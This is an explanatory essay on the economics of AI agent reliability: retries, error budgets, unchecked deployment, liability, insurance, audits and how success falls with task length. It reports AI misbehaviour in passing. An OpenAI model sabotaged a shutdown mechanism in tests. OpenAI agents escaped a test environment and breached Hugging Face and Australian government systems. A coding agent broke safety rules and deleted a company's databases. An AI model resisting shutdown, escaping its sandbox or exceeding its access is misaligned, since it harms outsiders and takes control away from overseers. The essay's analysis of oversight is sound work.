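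The argument about short useful lives applies best to error reduction, because that work often targets the tendencies of a particular model. Backups and restricted permissions protect against any model's mistakes. A good test suite can last even longer, as Bun's did when it remained useful after the program was rewritten in another language.

### What waiting costs

Suppose a service earns $100,000 a week but loses $20,000 of that to failures, and the firm expects to replace it 26 weeks from now. Four weeks of work would halve the failure costs. If the firm launches now and never does this work, it earns $2.08 million. If it does the work before launching, it earns $1.98 million. If it launches now and does the work while the service is running, it earns $2.3 million.

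Waiting is the worse choice in this example because the firm could have made the same improvements without giving up four weeks of income. When that is possible, waiting is better only if the early weeks would lose money or do lasting damage. Early use can also lead to better improvements by showing the firm which failures actually occur and which ones customers care about.

In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) defends this approach from experience. His team at OpenAI used Codex, the company's coding agent, to build an internal product of about a million lines, none of them written by hand. Three engineers, later seven, merged roughly 1,500 code changes in five months. Human review was optional, and when a test failed intermittently, the team often let the change through and dealt with the problem later. Lopopolo's reason is that the agents produced far more work than people had time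 to examine, so "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". He also credits real users with keeping the team's investments realistic.

Lopopolo works for the company that sells Codex, and his estimate that the team took a tenth of the usual time is not based on a comparison project. He says the same practice would be irresponsible where work moves slowly. The product had hundreds of internal users and a few outside testers, so mistakes reached a limited group. The team also did not spend lightly on everything. It built strict automatic checks on the code's structure much earlier than a small team normally would, which made it safer to skip slower human checks.

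### Error budgets

Google has long used error budgets to decide when a service is reliable enough. Google's *Embracing Risk* explains that each service has a reliability target, and its error budget is the gap between that target and 100%. A service that handles 2.5 million requests a day with a target of 99.99% is allowed to fail 250 of them. Developers can keep releasing new features while some of the budget remains. If failures use it up, releases stop for a while and spending shifts to testing and repairs.

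Google wants a service to exceed its reliability target only slightly, because extra reliability takes engineers away from new features and each further step can cost 100 times as much as the last. In one of its examples, raising availability from 99.9% to 99.99% for a service with $1 million in revenue would save 0.09% of that revenue, so the improvement is worth at most $900. Users may not notice the improvement if their own internet connection fails more often than the service. After buying YouTube in 2006, Google gave it a lower target than its business products because YouTube needed to add features quickly.

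An error budget settles arguments between people who want to release and people who want to wait, but only if the second group has the authority to stop a release and someone can count the failures. A web server usually detects when it has failed to answer a request, but an agent's silent failures don't count against the budget until somebody finds them.

Long tasks also provide fewer cases to count. A firm that runs 20 tasks a week completes 260 in a quarter, so a 99% target allows two failures. An agent that fails at twice the allowed rate would still stay within this budget in about one quarter out of nine, while an agent that fails at half the allowed rate would exceed it in about one out of seven. A budget for long tasks would have to cover a longer period or count smaller failures during each task.

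Some failures should not be budgeted for at all. In an example from Google, engineers can keep a contacts application running while they fix a fault that sometimes stops profile pictures from loading. But if the application shows one user's private contacts to another, Google considers it appropriate to shut the whole service down.

### Damage that another attempt can't undo

A check at the end of a task does not prevent harm the agent does along the way, and every retry adds another chance of harm. In the first retry example, each accepted result comes with one failed attempt on average. If one failure in 50 destroys data worth $10,000, the cost per accepted result rises from $140 to $340, even with a perfect check. Restricting what the agent can access is often a better remedy than trying to make it careful, so Anthropic keeps credentials separate from the code its agents write and run.

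Sometimes the agent has to commit to an action partway through a task, for instance by sending an order that the next step depends on. Zhao and colleagues analyse a case in which a wrong commitment is permanent and gives no later warning. Without a check, the agent has to repeat its reasoning at every step before committing. The number of repetitions per step grows with the logarithm of n/δ, where n is the number of steps and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. Going from ten steps with a 10% chance of failure to 1,000 steps with a 1% chance takes roughly 2.5 times as many repetitions per step. A perfect check at each step removes this increase, so spending on irreversible work should go into checking before the agent acts.

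Errors can also last because nobody replaces the system that makes them. Lopopolo found that Codex copied existing patterns in the code, including bad ones. His team once spent every Friday, a fifth of its working week, cleaning up the agents' code. It then gave the job to other agents, which look for poor code and propose small repairs every day. Lopopolo compares such flaws to a high-interest loan and admits that nobody yet knows how a codebase written entirely by agents holds up over several years.

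Suppose a hastily built system causes failures that cost $5,000 a week, and a sturdier version would prevent $4,000 of that. Replacing the system soon after launch for $50,000 would pay for itself in about 12 weeks. If other software comes to depend on it and the replacement cost rises to $300,000, breaking even would take 75 weeks. A firm that expects a much better model within months may keep putting the replacement off. Removing parts of a system can also be difficult. When the Anthropic engineer first tried to cut the harness back sharply, the results got worse and it was hard to tell which parts had mattered.

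For a firm like this, T in the break-even rule should be how long the system will actually stay in use. The $20,000 tool, which needed 19 weeks to pay off, looked like a waste when T was seven weeks. If the firm keeps the same model and set-up for two years, the tool saves about $109,000.

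## The case that high returns lead to unchecked deployment

A firm that relies on retries and quick repairs needs to know when its agent has failed. Some failures take months or years to show up, and looking for them sooner takes an expert's time. If the work pays well in the meantime and other people will bear much of the loss, the firm may profit most by accepting the work unchecked. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that AI will push firms towards this choice, because computing power keeps making agents cheaper while checking still depends on experienced people.

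### Two costs and two thresholds

Catalini and colleagues line up all tasks from the easiest to automate to the hardest and give each a number i between 0 and 1. Having an agent do task i costs

c_A(i) = i / K_C,

where K_C is the scale of automation, meaning computing power multiplied by the knowledge AI systems can draw on. Checking the result costs

c_H(i) = w × t_fb(i) / S_nm,

where w is the wage, t_fb is the feedback time (how long the truth about the result takes to come out) and S_nm is the stock of human experience. A compiler reports an error within milliseconds, but an investor may wait years to learn whether a venture was sound. Feedback time raises the cost because the checker has to answer for the result until then, even if reading it takes only an hour. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee a failure without waiting for it.

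A firm uses an agent when the agent's cost, c_A, is below the cost of a person, w. It pays for a check when the cost of the check, c_H, is below the verification budget, B. Catalini and colleagues define B as the most the firm will pay for safety, or as the economic value of the task.

Suppose w is $100, S_nm is 10 and B is $500, and an agent can do either of two tasks for $50. The first task has a feedback time of 20, so a check costs $200, and the firm pays for it because that is less than B. The second has a feedback time of 80, so a check would cost $800, and the firm deploys the work unchecked. The firm's choice changes at a feedback time of 50, where a check costs $500, the same as B.

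The two thresholds create four zones:

| | Check costs less than B | Check costs B or more |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent costs less than w** | Safe industrial zone: agents do the work and people check it | Runaway risk zone: agents do the work and nobody checks it |
| **Agent costs w or more** | Human artisan zone: people do work that others can afford to check | Pure tacit zone: people do work that nobody can afford to check |

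If K_C is 0.005, agents are cheaper than people for the easier half of all tasks. Doubling K_C makes agents cheaper for almost every task but doesn't make any check cheaper, so the tasks in the pure tacit zone move into the runaway risk zone.

Catalini and colleagues compare the cost of the agent and the cost of the check with separate thresholds, and never add the two costs. In the example, the agent and the check together cost $250 for the first task, while a person would do it for $100. Using the agent makes sense only if the person's work would need much the same check. Where people need less checking than agents do, firms should give people more of the work than the model predicts.

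### How unchecked work adds up

The amount of unverified output that goes wrong is

X_A = (1 − τ) × (1 − s_v) × L_a.

Here L_a is the amount of agent work that firms deploy, s_v is the share of it that people can afford to check, and τ (alignment) is how closely the agents' work matches what people wanted, on a scale from 0 to 1. Catalini and colleagues call X_A a "Trojan Horse" externality (an externality is a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision). Such output passes automated tests and earns revenue until its faults emerge. One of their examples is an agent-run hedge fund that earns steady returns while building up the risk of a rare, ruinous loss.

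Suppose firms deploy 1,000 units of agent work, people can check 70% of it, and τ is 0.9. X_A is then 30 units. If deployment doubles and the checked share falls to 50%, X_A rises to 100 units, even though the agents are no worse. These figures assume perfect checks. If the checks missed 10% of failures, X_A in the first case would be 37 units.

Catalini and colleagues mainly have in mind agents that pursue a measurable target at the expense of what people meant, though an ordinary mistake in unchecked work does the same kind of damage. As evidence that agents drift from their instructions, they cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown reduced that to seven. Some misbehaviour is therefore easy to reduce, and a firm can lower X_A without checking more work.

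### Why checking could fall behind

The prediction that unchecked work will grow depends partly on what happens to human experience. In the model, people gain experience from routine work and deliberate practice, and some of it fades over time. The stock settles at

S_nm = (T_m + T_sim) / d,

where T_m is the share of time people spend on routine work, T_sim the share they spend on practice, and d the rate at which experience fades. With T_m at 0.5, no practice and d at 0.05, the stock is 10, as in the example above. If agents take over half of the routine work, it falls to 5. A task with a feedback time of 30 then costs $600 to check instead of $300, which puts it over the $500 budget. To prevent this, people would have to spend a quarter of their time practising.

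Catalini and colleagues use the term "missing junior loop" for junior staff losing the work that would have trained them as checkers. They cite Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. That decline is consistent with junior staff losing this work, but it doesn't show that checking has become worse or more expensive.

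Experts may also become too expensive. If an expert with twice the experience checks work in half the time but charges three times the hourly rate, each check costs 50% more. Every correction an expert makes can also become training data, which helps agents take over more of the expert's field.

However, feedback times can also fall. During the rewrite, Bun's test suite exposed many faults that users might otherwise have discovered over months. Catalini and colleagues accept this and treat any check a computer can run, such as a software test, as part of execution, which gets cheaper with computing power. Their argument therefore applies to the faults that tests miss, and how much tests miss varies widely between kinds of work.

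### Does more valuable work get more checking?

If B is the value of the task, high returns should lead to more checking. The firm in the example would pay for the $800 check once the task was worth more than $800. Valuable work goes unchecked only if the cost of checking it rises faster than its value.

Suppose a longer task is worth ten times as much, so B rises from $500 to $5,000. If its feedback time also rises tenfold, from 40 to 400, a check costs $4,000 and the firm still pays for it. If the feedback time rises to 800, a check costs $8,000 and the firm skips it. Catalini and colleagues offer no evidence on which case is more common. A long software job with a good test suite is probably like the first case, and a long-term business strategy is probably like the second.

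Their answer to the objection is that B depends on what the firm itself would lose. They have the firm choose B to minimise

C(B) + ℓ × (1 − τ) × (1 − s_v(B)) × L_a,

where C(B) is what checking costs and ℓ is the priced liability, the amount the firm has to pay for each unit of unchecked failure. The best budget rises with ℓ and with the amount of work deployed, and falls as the agents become better aligned.

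Suppose a firm runs 10,000 tasks, 5% of them fail, and each failure causes a $1,000 loss. Without checks, the losses come to $500,000. Suppose also that each $100,000 spent on an automated checking system reduces the remaining losses by a factor of about 2.7. If the firm bears all the losses, it should spend about $161,000, which leaves $100,000 in losses. If it bears only a fifth of them, it has no financial reason to spend anything, because even the first dollar would save it no more than a dollar, and other people bear the remaining $400,000 in losses.

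This supports the pessimistic view only for certain failures. Catalini and colleagues include the extra output that checking makes possible in their full formula for profit, but leave it out when they calculate the best budget. If customers refuse to pay for failed work, the firm loses revenue as well as paying for damage, so it has more reason to check. The danger is greatest when failed work still earns money, either because nobody notices the failure or because it harms someone other than the customer.

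The claim that firms check more as they deploy more holds for checks like an automated test suite, which a firm pays for once and can use on every task. But if people review each task separately, reviewing twice as many tasks costs twice as much, so deploying more gives the firm no more reason to check any one of them.

### What the model can't yet establish

Catalini and colleagues did not fit their model to data. They take the wage, the verification budget and the growth of automation as given, and they leave the full mathematics of several extensions to a later version. The model therefore doesn't show whether the runaway risk zone contains 2% of agent work or 60%. To find out, someone would have to record how much agent work firms accept unchecked, how often it fails and who pays.

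The historical cases in the paper don't fill this gap. One is Zillow Offers, a home-buying business that collapsed in 2021 after its pricing model systematically overvalued houses. Zillow carried the risk on its own balance sheet, so the case shows that firms can misjudge an automated system even when they bear the loss, but not that they push losses onto others.

Another uncertain point is what happens when AI checks AI. Such checks get cheaper with computing power, which should bring more work within the budget. Catalini and colleagues reply that an agent and its checker may share blind spots, so the firm gains confidence without gaining safety. In their model, alignment settles at

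τ = T_nm / (T_nm + η × Δm),

where T_nm is the human time spent on oversight, η is how readily agents drift, and Δm is the share of tasks agents can do cheaply minus the share people can afford to check. When AI does the checking, they multiply η by a penalty, κ, which they assume is much larger than 1.

With T_nm at 0.3, η at 1 and the gap Δm at 0.3, alignment settles at 0.5. If AI checkers reduce the gap to 0.1, alignment rises to 0.6 when the penalty κ is 2, but falls to about 0.38 when κ is 5. The checkers reduce alignment only if κ is above 3, the factor by which they narrowed the gap. Catalini and colleagues don't estimate κ, so their warning could be right for one pair of models and wrong for another. They recommend checkers that work independently of the agent, which implies that firms can lower the penalty.

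### How losses end up with other people

The remaining support for the argument comes from ℓ, the part of the loss that a firm has to pay. Limited liability can keep ℓ low. A company's owners usually can't lose more than they have invested, so a company with $10 million in assets can't pay for $100 million in damage.

Suppose such a company runs an agent with a 1% chance of causing that much damage. The expected harm is $1 million, but the company expects to pay only $100,000. A safeguard that costs $300,000 and halves the risk would save $500,000 on average. The company would save only $50,000 of that, so it has no financial reason to buy the safeguard.

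Limited liability matters most for small firms that give agents access to valuable systems. The largest AI developers could pay a $100 million claim, so it affects them mainly in much larger disasters.

A firm has less incentive to prevent harm when it falls on outsiders, even if the firm could afford to pay for it. A dissatisfied customer can refuse to pay or switch to a competitor, but an outsider has to discover the harm, trace it to an agent and prove a claim, and may not bother if the loss is small. In the earlier example, the user bore only $240 of a $12,000 loss, so they had no financial reason to spend $500 on prevention, however much money they had.

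Catalini and colleagues add that checking benefits competitors. When one firm discovers a new kind of failure, others can learn from it without paying for the investigation. Each firm would therefore prefer that another do the work, even though all would gain from it.

### Who lost and who paid in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the UK law firm Stewarts, reports that Hugging Face announced it had contained the breach. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for complete records of the agents' actions and $100 million worth of computing power. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July.

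*OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that a public-interest law group sued OpenAI in September, arguing that the company is responsible for what its agents do. The group wants a court order against further hacking, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

The Australian government learned of a breach by an OpenAI model nearly three months after it happened. The model accessed non-public statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance system, on 18 June, and OpenAI's agents breached several other government websites that month. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it wrote to a publicly available email address. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*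 (2026) reports these dates and OpenAI's assurance that the model accessed no personal health records.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in October and promised faster notice and more monitoring. The Straits Times' account of the hearing mentions no compensation. Australia had to set up a task force to investigate. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays within the government too.

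OpenAI also faced some consequences, including pauses in its own work and a review of its agents' tests going back to November 2025. But it discovered the Australian breaches only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to look through earlier incidents, and until then it had faced no consequences from the Medicare breach.

These incidents show how an agent's failure can harm people who never chose to use the agent. They are weaker evidence that high returns lead to unchecked deployment, because they happened while OpenAI was developing and testing its models. No customer was paying for the work or had decided to skip a check.

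Agents can also harm the customers who use them. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production databases and backups of PocketOS, a software company, in nine seconds. The agent broke safety rules and used a credential that gave it more access than it needed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). PocketOS suffered the loss directly, which gave it a strong reason to restrict access next time.

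### Making firms pay for the damage

Catalini and colleagues want governments to raise ℓ through strict liability, which makes a firm pay for the harm it causes even if nobody proves it was careless. In MIT Sloan's account of the research, Catalini favours shaping incentives over slowing AI development because he expects competition to defeat restrictions on how firms use AI.

Strict liability works only if the harm is discovered. If victims discover one failure in five and the firm pays in full for those, it bears a fifth of the total loss. In the example with 10,000 tasks, it would again spend nothing on checking. The law could set damages at five times the loss, but the firm would then have even more reason to hide failures. Mandatory reporting, with penalties for failing to report, addresses concealment more directly.

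The Australian government has accepted all the recommendations of a review that followed the Medicare breach and plans to introduce legislation in 2027, according to the Czech magazine Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. AI companies would have to report misbehaving models and cyber incidents immediately, and a new regulator would evaluate models independently and be able to impose sanctions. OpenAI and Anthropic, which for now decide for themselves whether to disclose break-ins by their agents, have both told parliament that they would welcome mandatory reporting of them.

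Criminal charges are also possible. Associated Press' *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI. A prosecution could deter a company that treats damages as a business expense, but it would not by itself repay victims.

To deal with limited liability, Catalini and colleagues suggest requiring firms that run highly autonomous agents to post financial guarantees in proportion to the possible harm. If the company with $10 million in assets had to guarantee $100 million, the $300,000 safeguard would save the company $500,000 on average, so the company would buy it. But few small firms could provide such a guarantee, and Catalini and colleagues expect high-assurance work to become concentrated among a few firms with large balance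 sheets.

Strict liability can also discourage useful work, because a firm that has to pay for all the harm it does to outsiders but can't charge them for the benefits may do too little of it. This is a reason to match payments to actual harm, and to set them higher only for failures that tend to stay hidden.

### Can insurance supply the missing incentive?

An insurer that charges careless firms more can give them a reason to check their agents' work before anything goes wrong. It can also pay victims when the firm can't. But insurance only covers losses the firm would otherwise have to bear, so a firm that expects to escape liability has little reason to buy it.

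Many insurers are trying to avoid these risks. The Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes standard wording for much of the US market. In January 2026, it introduced forms that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies, which businesses buy to cover claims by outsiders. The main form excludes injuries, property damage and advertising-related claims such as defamation. A narrower one excludes only the advertising-related claims, and a third deals with products and completed work, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*.

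Some insurers want to go further. *The coverage gap*, from aicentral, reports that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American have asked US state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard corporate policies. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no plans to apply its exclusion immediately.

The ISO exclusions are optional, and Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026) points out that other policies may still pay for some AI losses. Much depends on whose policy it is and what the agent did:

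| Policy | What it may pay for | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Outsiders' claims for injury, property damage or defamation | The insurer may have added an AI exclusion |
| Cyber policy of the victim | A break-in, even when an AI agent carries it out | The limit for AI losses may be low |
| Cyber policy of the firm running the agent | Attacks on that firm's own systems | It may not pay for damage the agent does elsewhere |
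| Errors and omissions | Claims that a firm did its work badly | The claimant generally has to allege a wrongful act by the firm |

Stewarts expects the cyber policy of a victim like Hugging Face to be the most likely to pay. The firm running the agent would then lose money only if the victim's insurer recovered the payout from it. The PocketOS loss may not be covered, because insurers usually write cyber policies with an intruder in mind, and an agent that deletes its own company's data with valid credentials may not count as one. Even policies that explicitly cover AI may pay little. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a $5 million policy that pays at most $500,000 for an AI claim.

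Developments since October mostly point towards less insurance cover for AI. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, says AI exclusions are spreading through general liability and professional policies, and that most businesses haven't checked theirs. Erin Kenneally, interviewed by Hinton (2026) in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, says insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it, though her company sells underwriters the evidence they would need to price AI risks. Neither gives a reliable market-wide count. Carrier Management (2026) quotes a lawyer who has seen more insurers ask to use the ISO forms. Insurance News quotes Darryl Smith, a partner at the law firm Clyde & Co, who expects the 2026 renewals to give the first real indication of how widely insurers intend to use them.

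An insurance exclusion can make a firm more careful, since the firm would have to pay for failures itself. But this works only if the firm knows about the exclusion and has enough money to lose. Otherwise the firm behaves as before, and the victim may have nobody to collect from.

Insurers are cautious partly because one faulty model could harm many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of a $100,000 loss in a given year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, or $10 million, and will rarely receive more than 130. If all the losses come from the same model failing, there is a 1% chance each year of 10,000 claims, or $1 billion. The average annual loss is the same, but the insurer needs far more capital to survive the bad year. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry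 could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims from one widely used model.

New insurers are trying to manage the risk by monitoring agents. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that the start-up Harbor raised $10 million in October to monitor companies' agents, block harmful actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money. Catalini and colleagues predict this kind of business, in which a company sells a guaranteed result along with the software. If monitoring shortens the feedback time of the $800 task from 80 to 40, a check costs $400, which is within the budget. But Harbor's funding round is a tenth of the value of the computing power Hugging Face demanded, so such firms will need much larger backers to cover serious failures.

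Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that private insurers may never be able to cover the most extreme risks. For other risks, they want standard incident reports and records of agents' actions, so that insurers can tell careful firms from careless ones. Without this information, careful firms pay for the mistakes of careless ones and have less reason to remain careful.

### Audits and fines

In July 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, the first US state law to require independent audits of leading AI developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York, which require transparency and safety reporting but not outside audits. Cooley (2026) sees a shift from asking companies to document how they manage risk to asking them to show that their procedures work.

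The law requires developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, to hire an independent auditor annually if their revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits don't begin until 2028. Developers must also report critical safety incidents and publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. According to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), these include risks from a developer's internal use of its models. Internal use matters because a test can harm outsiders before a model has any customers.

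The fines are too small to change much on their own. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If OpenAI's annual revenue is near the reported $70 billion, it earns $1 million in about eight minutes. The EU's AI Act sets a much higher maximum for providers of general-purpose models, at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. With $70 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $2.1 billion. If a developer of that size put its chance of receiving the maximum fine at 1%, the expected cost would be $10,000 for a first violation in Illinois and $21 million in the EU. Actual fines may be far below the maximum, and victims don't normally receive the money.

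An audit can still be useful when the fine is small, because customers, insurers and courts can act on what the auditor finds. Its usefulness depends on the auditor's independence, but under SB 315 the developer chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. A federal proposal would have the government license and oversee auditing organisations, and Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system, according to DLA Piper (2026).

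SB 315 also doesn't cover most everyday agent work. It requires an auditor to examine a developer's safety procedures once a year, but it doesn't require anyone to check the contract, program or financial report that an agent produces for a customer. A firm that receives such work will still have to weigh the cost of a check against its own expected loss without one.

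## How success falls with task length and what that does to cost

A firm needs to know how often an agent fails on tasks of a given length to decide whether a check or a better agent is worth buying. It can calculate this from the formula P = q^n only if someone can count the steps. Ord solved this by replacing steps with time, which METR records for every task in its set.

### A constant chance of failure

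Ord's first model says that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, counting the minutes a skilled person would need. Statisticians call the chance of failing in the next stretch, given no failure so far, the hazard rate. If it is constant, the chance of completing a task of length t is

p(t) = 2^(−t/h),

where h is the 50% horizon. The horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a two-hour horizon completes 50% of two-hour tasks, 25% of four-hour tasks and 6% of eight-hour tasks.

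In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, Ord fitted this curve to METR's results and found that it matched them about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. He did not make a formal statistical comparison. A constant hazard would suggest that long tasks consist of many subtasks, any of which can make the whole task fail, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

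People's success rates fell more slowly than the same curve would predict. In METR's data, they completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks, whereas a constant hazard would give 0.4% at 12 hours. (Ord's paper gives 6.25% because it halves the success rate each time the task length doubles, when it should square the rate.) Ord thought people might be better at correcting their mistakes, or that the data might mix people of different ability.

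### A falling chance of failure

Ord changed his mind in February 2026 because of an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, which has a second number, k, for how the hazard changes during a task:

p(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Adding a parameter to a curve never makes its best fit worse, so a better fit alone proves little. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord was convinced that the hazard falls because k was significantly below 1 for every model. It was about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people, so each time the work done so far doubles, the hazard drops by about 24% for those agents and 35% for people.

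The effect on success depends on how long the task is compared with the 50% horizon:

| Task length | k = 1 | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Half the horizon | 71% | 63% | 58% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

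A lower k therefore means higher success on long tasks and lower success on short ones. It also accounts for the human results, since a k of 0.37 predicts 22% success on 12-hour tasks.

Newer models had longer horizons because their hazard was lower throughout the task, while k hardly changed. The estimates for single models are noisy, though. Claude Opus 4.5 had a very long 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon, so Ord expected its k to be closer to the human value. He was puzzled to find that its estimated k was similar to those of other agents.

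### How long a task can an agent complete 99% of the time?

The choice of curve matters most to a firm that needs high reliability. Claude Opus 4.6 has an estimated 50% horizon of 12 hours, and the table shows the longest task an agent with that horizon could complete at each success rate. The last column uses a log-logistic curve, the type METR uses, and sets the 80% horizon at a fifth of the 50% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025, preprint) reported roughly that ratio.

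| Success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 90% | 1.8 hours | 31 minutes | 56 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 37 seconds | 3.5 minutes |

The horizons predicted by the three curves differ by a factor of about two at 80% success and 17 at 99%. The gap was wider in the fits Ord compared, where the Weibull's 99% horizon was a twentieth of the log-logistic's. The log-logistic fitted the data slightly better, but he leans towards the Weibull because he finds it more plausible on general grounds. He concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

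METR's reported 80% horizons can't settle whether the hazard is constant or falls during a task. The 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon under a constant hazard, and about a seventh under a Weibull model with k = 0.6. METR's ratio is a fifth, which lies between the two. But METR calculates its 80% horizons from the curve it fitted, so they partly reflect its choice of curve.

When agents will become reliable is just as uncertain. If horizons double every seven months and the shape of the curve stays the same, the 99% horizon reaches any given task length about four years after the 50% horizon does under a constant hazard, or about six years after with a k of 0.6.

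### Do agents get safer as they work?

METR compares different tasks rather than following a single task from start to finish, so a falling hazard can appear in its data even if an agent doesn't make fewer mistakes as it works through a task.

Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The hazard is constant within every task. On average, the agent completes 38% of four-hour tasks and 25% of eight-hour tasks. Almost all the long tasks it completes are easy ones, so the second four hours look much safer than the first, with a success rate of about two-thirds (25% divided by 38%) instead of 38%. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

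Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that any Weibull curve with k below 1 could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard, or even a rising one. The same is true of METR's curve, unless it is unusually steep. More data of the same kind would not resolve this ambiguity.

Repeated runs of the same task can help show how the hazard changes within a task. If every task has a constant hazard, an agent is as likely to complete a one-hour task twice in a row as to complete a two-hour task once. If the hazard within each task falls with a k of 0.6, completing the one-hour task twice is as likely as completing a 3.2-hour task once. If it rises with a k of 2, the equivalent is a 1.4-hour task.

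When Zhao applied this test to METR's individual runs, the typical result for the leading models was about 1.4 hours in the newer data and 1.3 hours in the older. No model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. All five leading models in the older data showed a rising hazard, even when Zhao compared only runs that started at different times. The newer data are less clear, because three of the five models that allowed the same comparison showed a rising hazard, but none of the ten leading models did when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing.

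Zhao lists many assumptions behind these results, in particular that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length and that a two-hour task behaves like the first two hours of a longer one. If the second assumption is false, the results may only mean that tasks become harder for agents faster than they become longer for people. The paper is a preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics and wrote the code, although Zhao reports checking the proofs and results personally. An experiment that gave agents the same task at several lengths would be more convincing than any reanalysis of METR's data.

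The answer affects how a firm should run a long job. Suppose an agent with a two-hour horizon and a k of 0.6 has completed the first half of an eight-hour task, which gives it a 58% chance of finishing. If agents become less likely to fail as they work, handing the second half to a fresh agent would lower that chance to 35%. If tasks simply differ in difficulty, the agent's success so far suggests that this task is probably easy, and a fresh agent would do just as well.

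### Work in which length matters less

Success falls more with task length in some kinds of work than in others. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks that would take a person from under five minutes to more than two hours. They scored each attempt by the share of subtasks the agent completed, weighted by importance. In software engineering, the average score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. In document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

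The ranking of models also changed with task length, so a firm can't pick an agent for long jobs by its results on short ones. The strongest models were the most likely to break down partway through and start using their tools incoherently, which happened in up to 19% of runs. Khanal and colleagues attribute this to the models' more ambitious plans. Giving agents a memory of earlier steps did not improve any model's scores on long tasks.

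METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) left some benchmarks out of its main analysis because how long a task takes people predicted AI success too weakly for a time horizon to mean much. For work like the tasks in those benchmarks, a firm would do better to sort tasks by some other indicator of difficulty.

### What one success costs

If an agent costs r dollars per hour of human work, and the firm repeats the task until it succeeds, the average cost is

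cost per success = r × t / p(t).

This assumes the firm pays in full for every failed attempt, and it leaves out the cost of checking. The table uses an agent that costs $10 per human-hour and has a two-hour horizon, and a person who costs $120 an hour.

| Task length | Agent, constant hazard | Agent, Weibull with k = 0.6 | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $14 | $16 | $120 |
| 2 hours | $40 | $40 | $240 |
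| 4 hours | $160 | $114 | $480 |
| 8 hours | $1,280 | $390 | $960 |
| 16 hours | $41,000 | $1,800 | $1,920 |
| 40 hours | $419 million | $26,000 | $4,800 |

The person's cost rises in proportion to task length, while the agent's rises faster because longer tasks also need more attempts. The eight-hour task takes 16 attempts at $80 each under a constant hazard, which costs more than the person. Under the Weibull curve, it takes about five attempts and costs less than half as much as the person. By 40 hours, the agent costs more than the person under either curve.

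The AI's cost advantage on the eight-hour task is sensitive to k. Zhao notes that Hamilton's estimates of k for the best models ranged from 0.6 to 0.9. At 0.9, the task costs about $890 per success, only slightly less than paying the person to do it.

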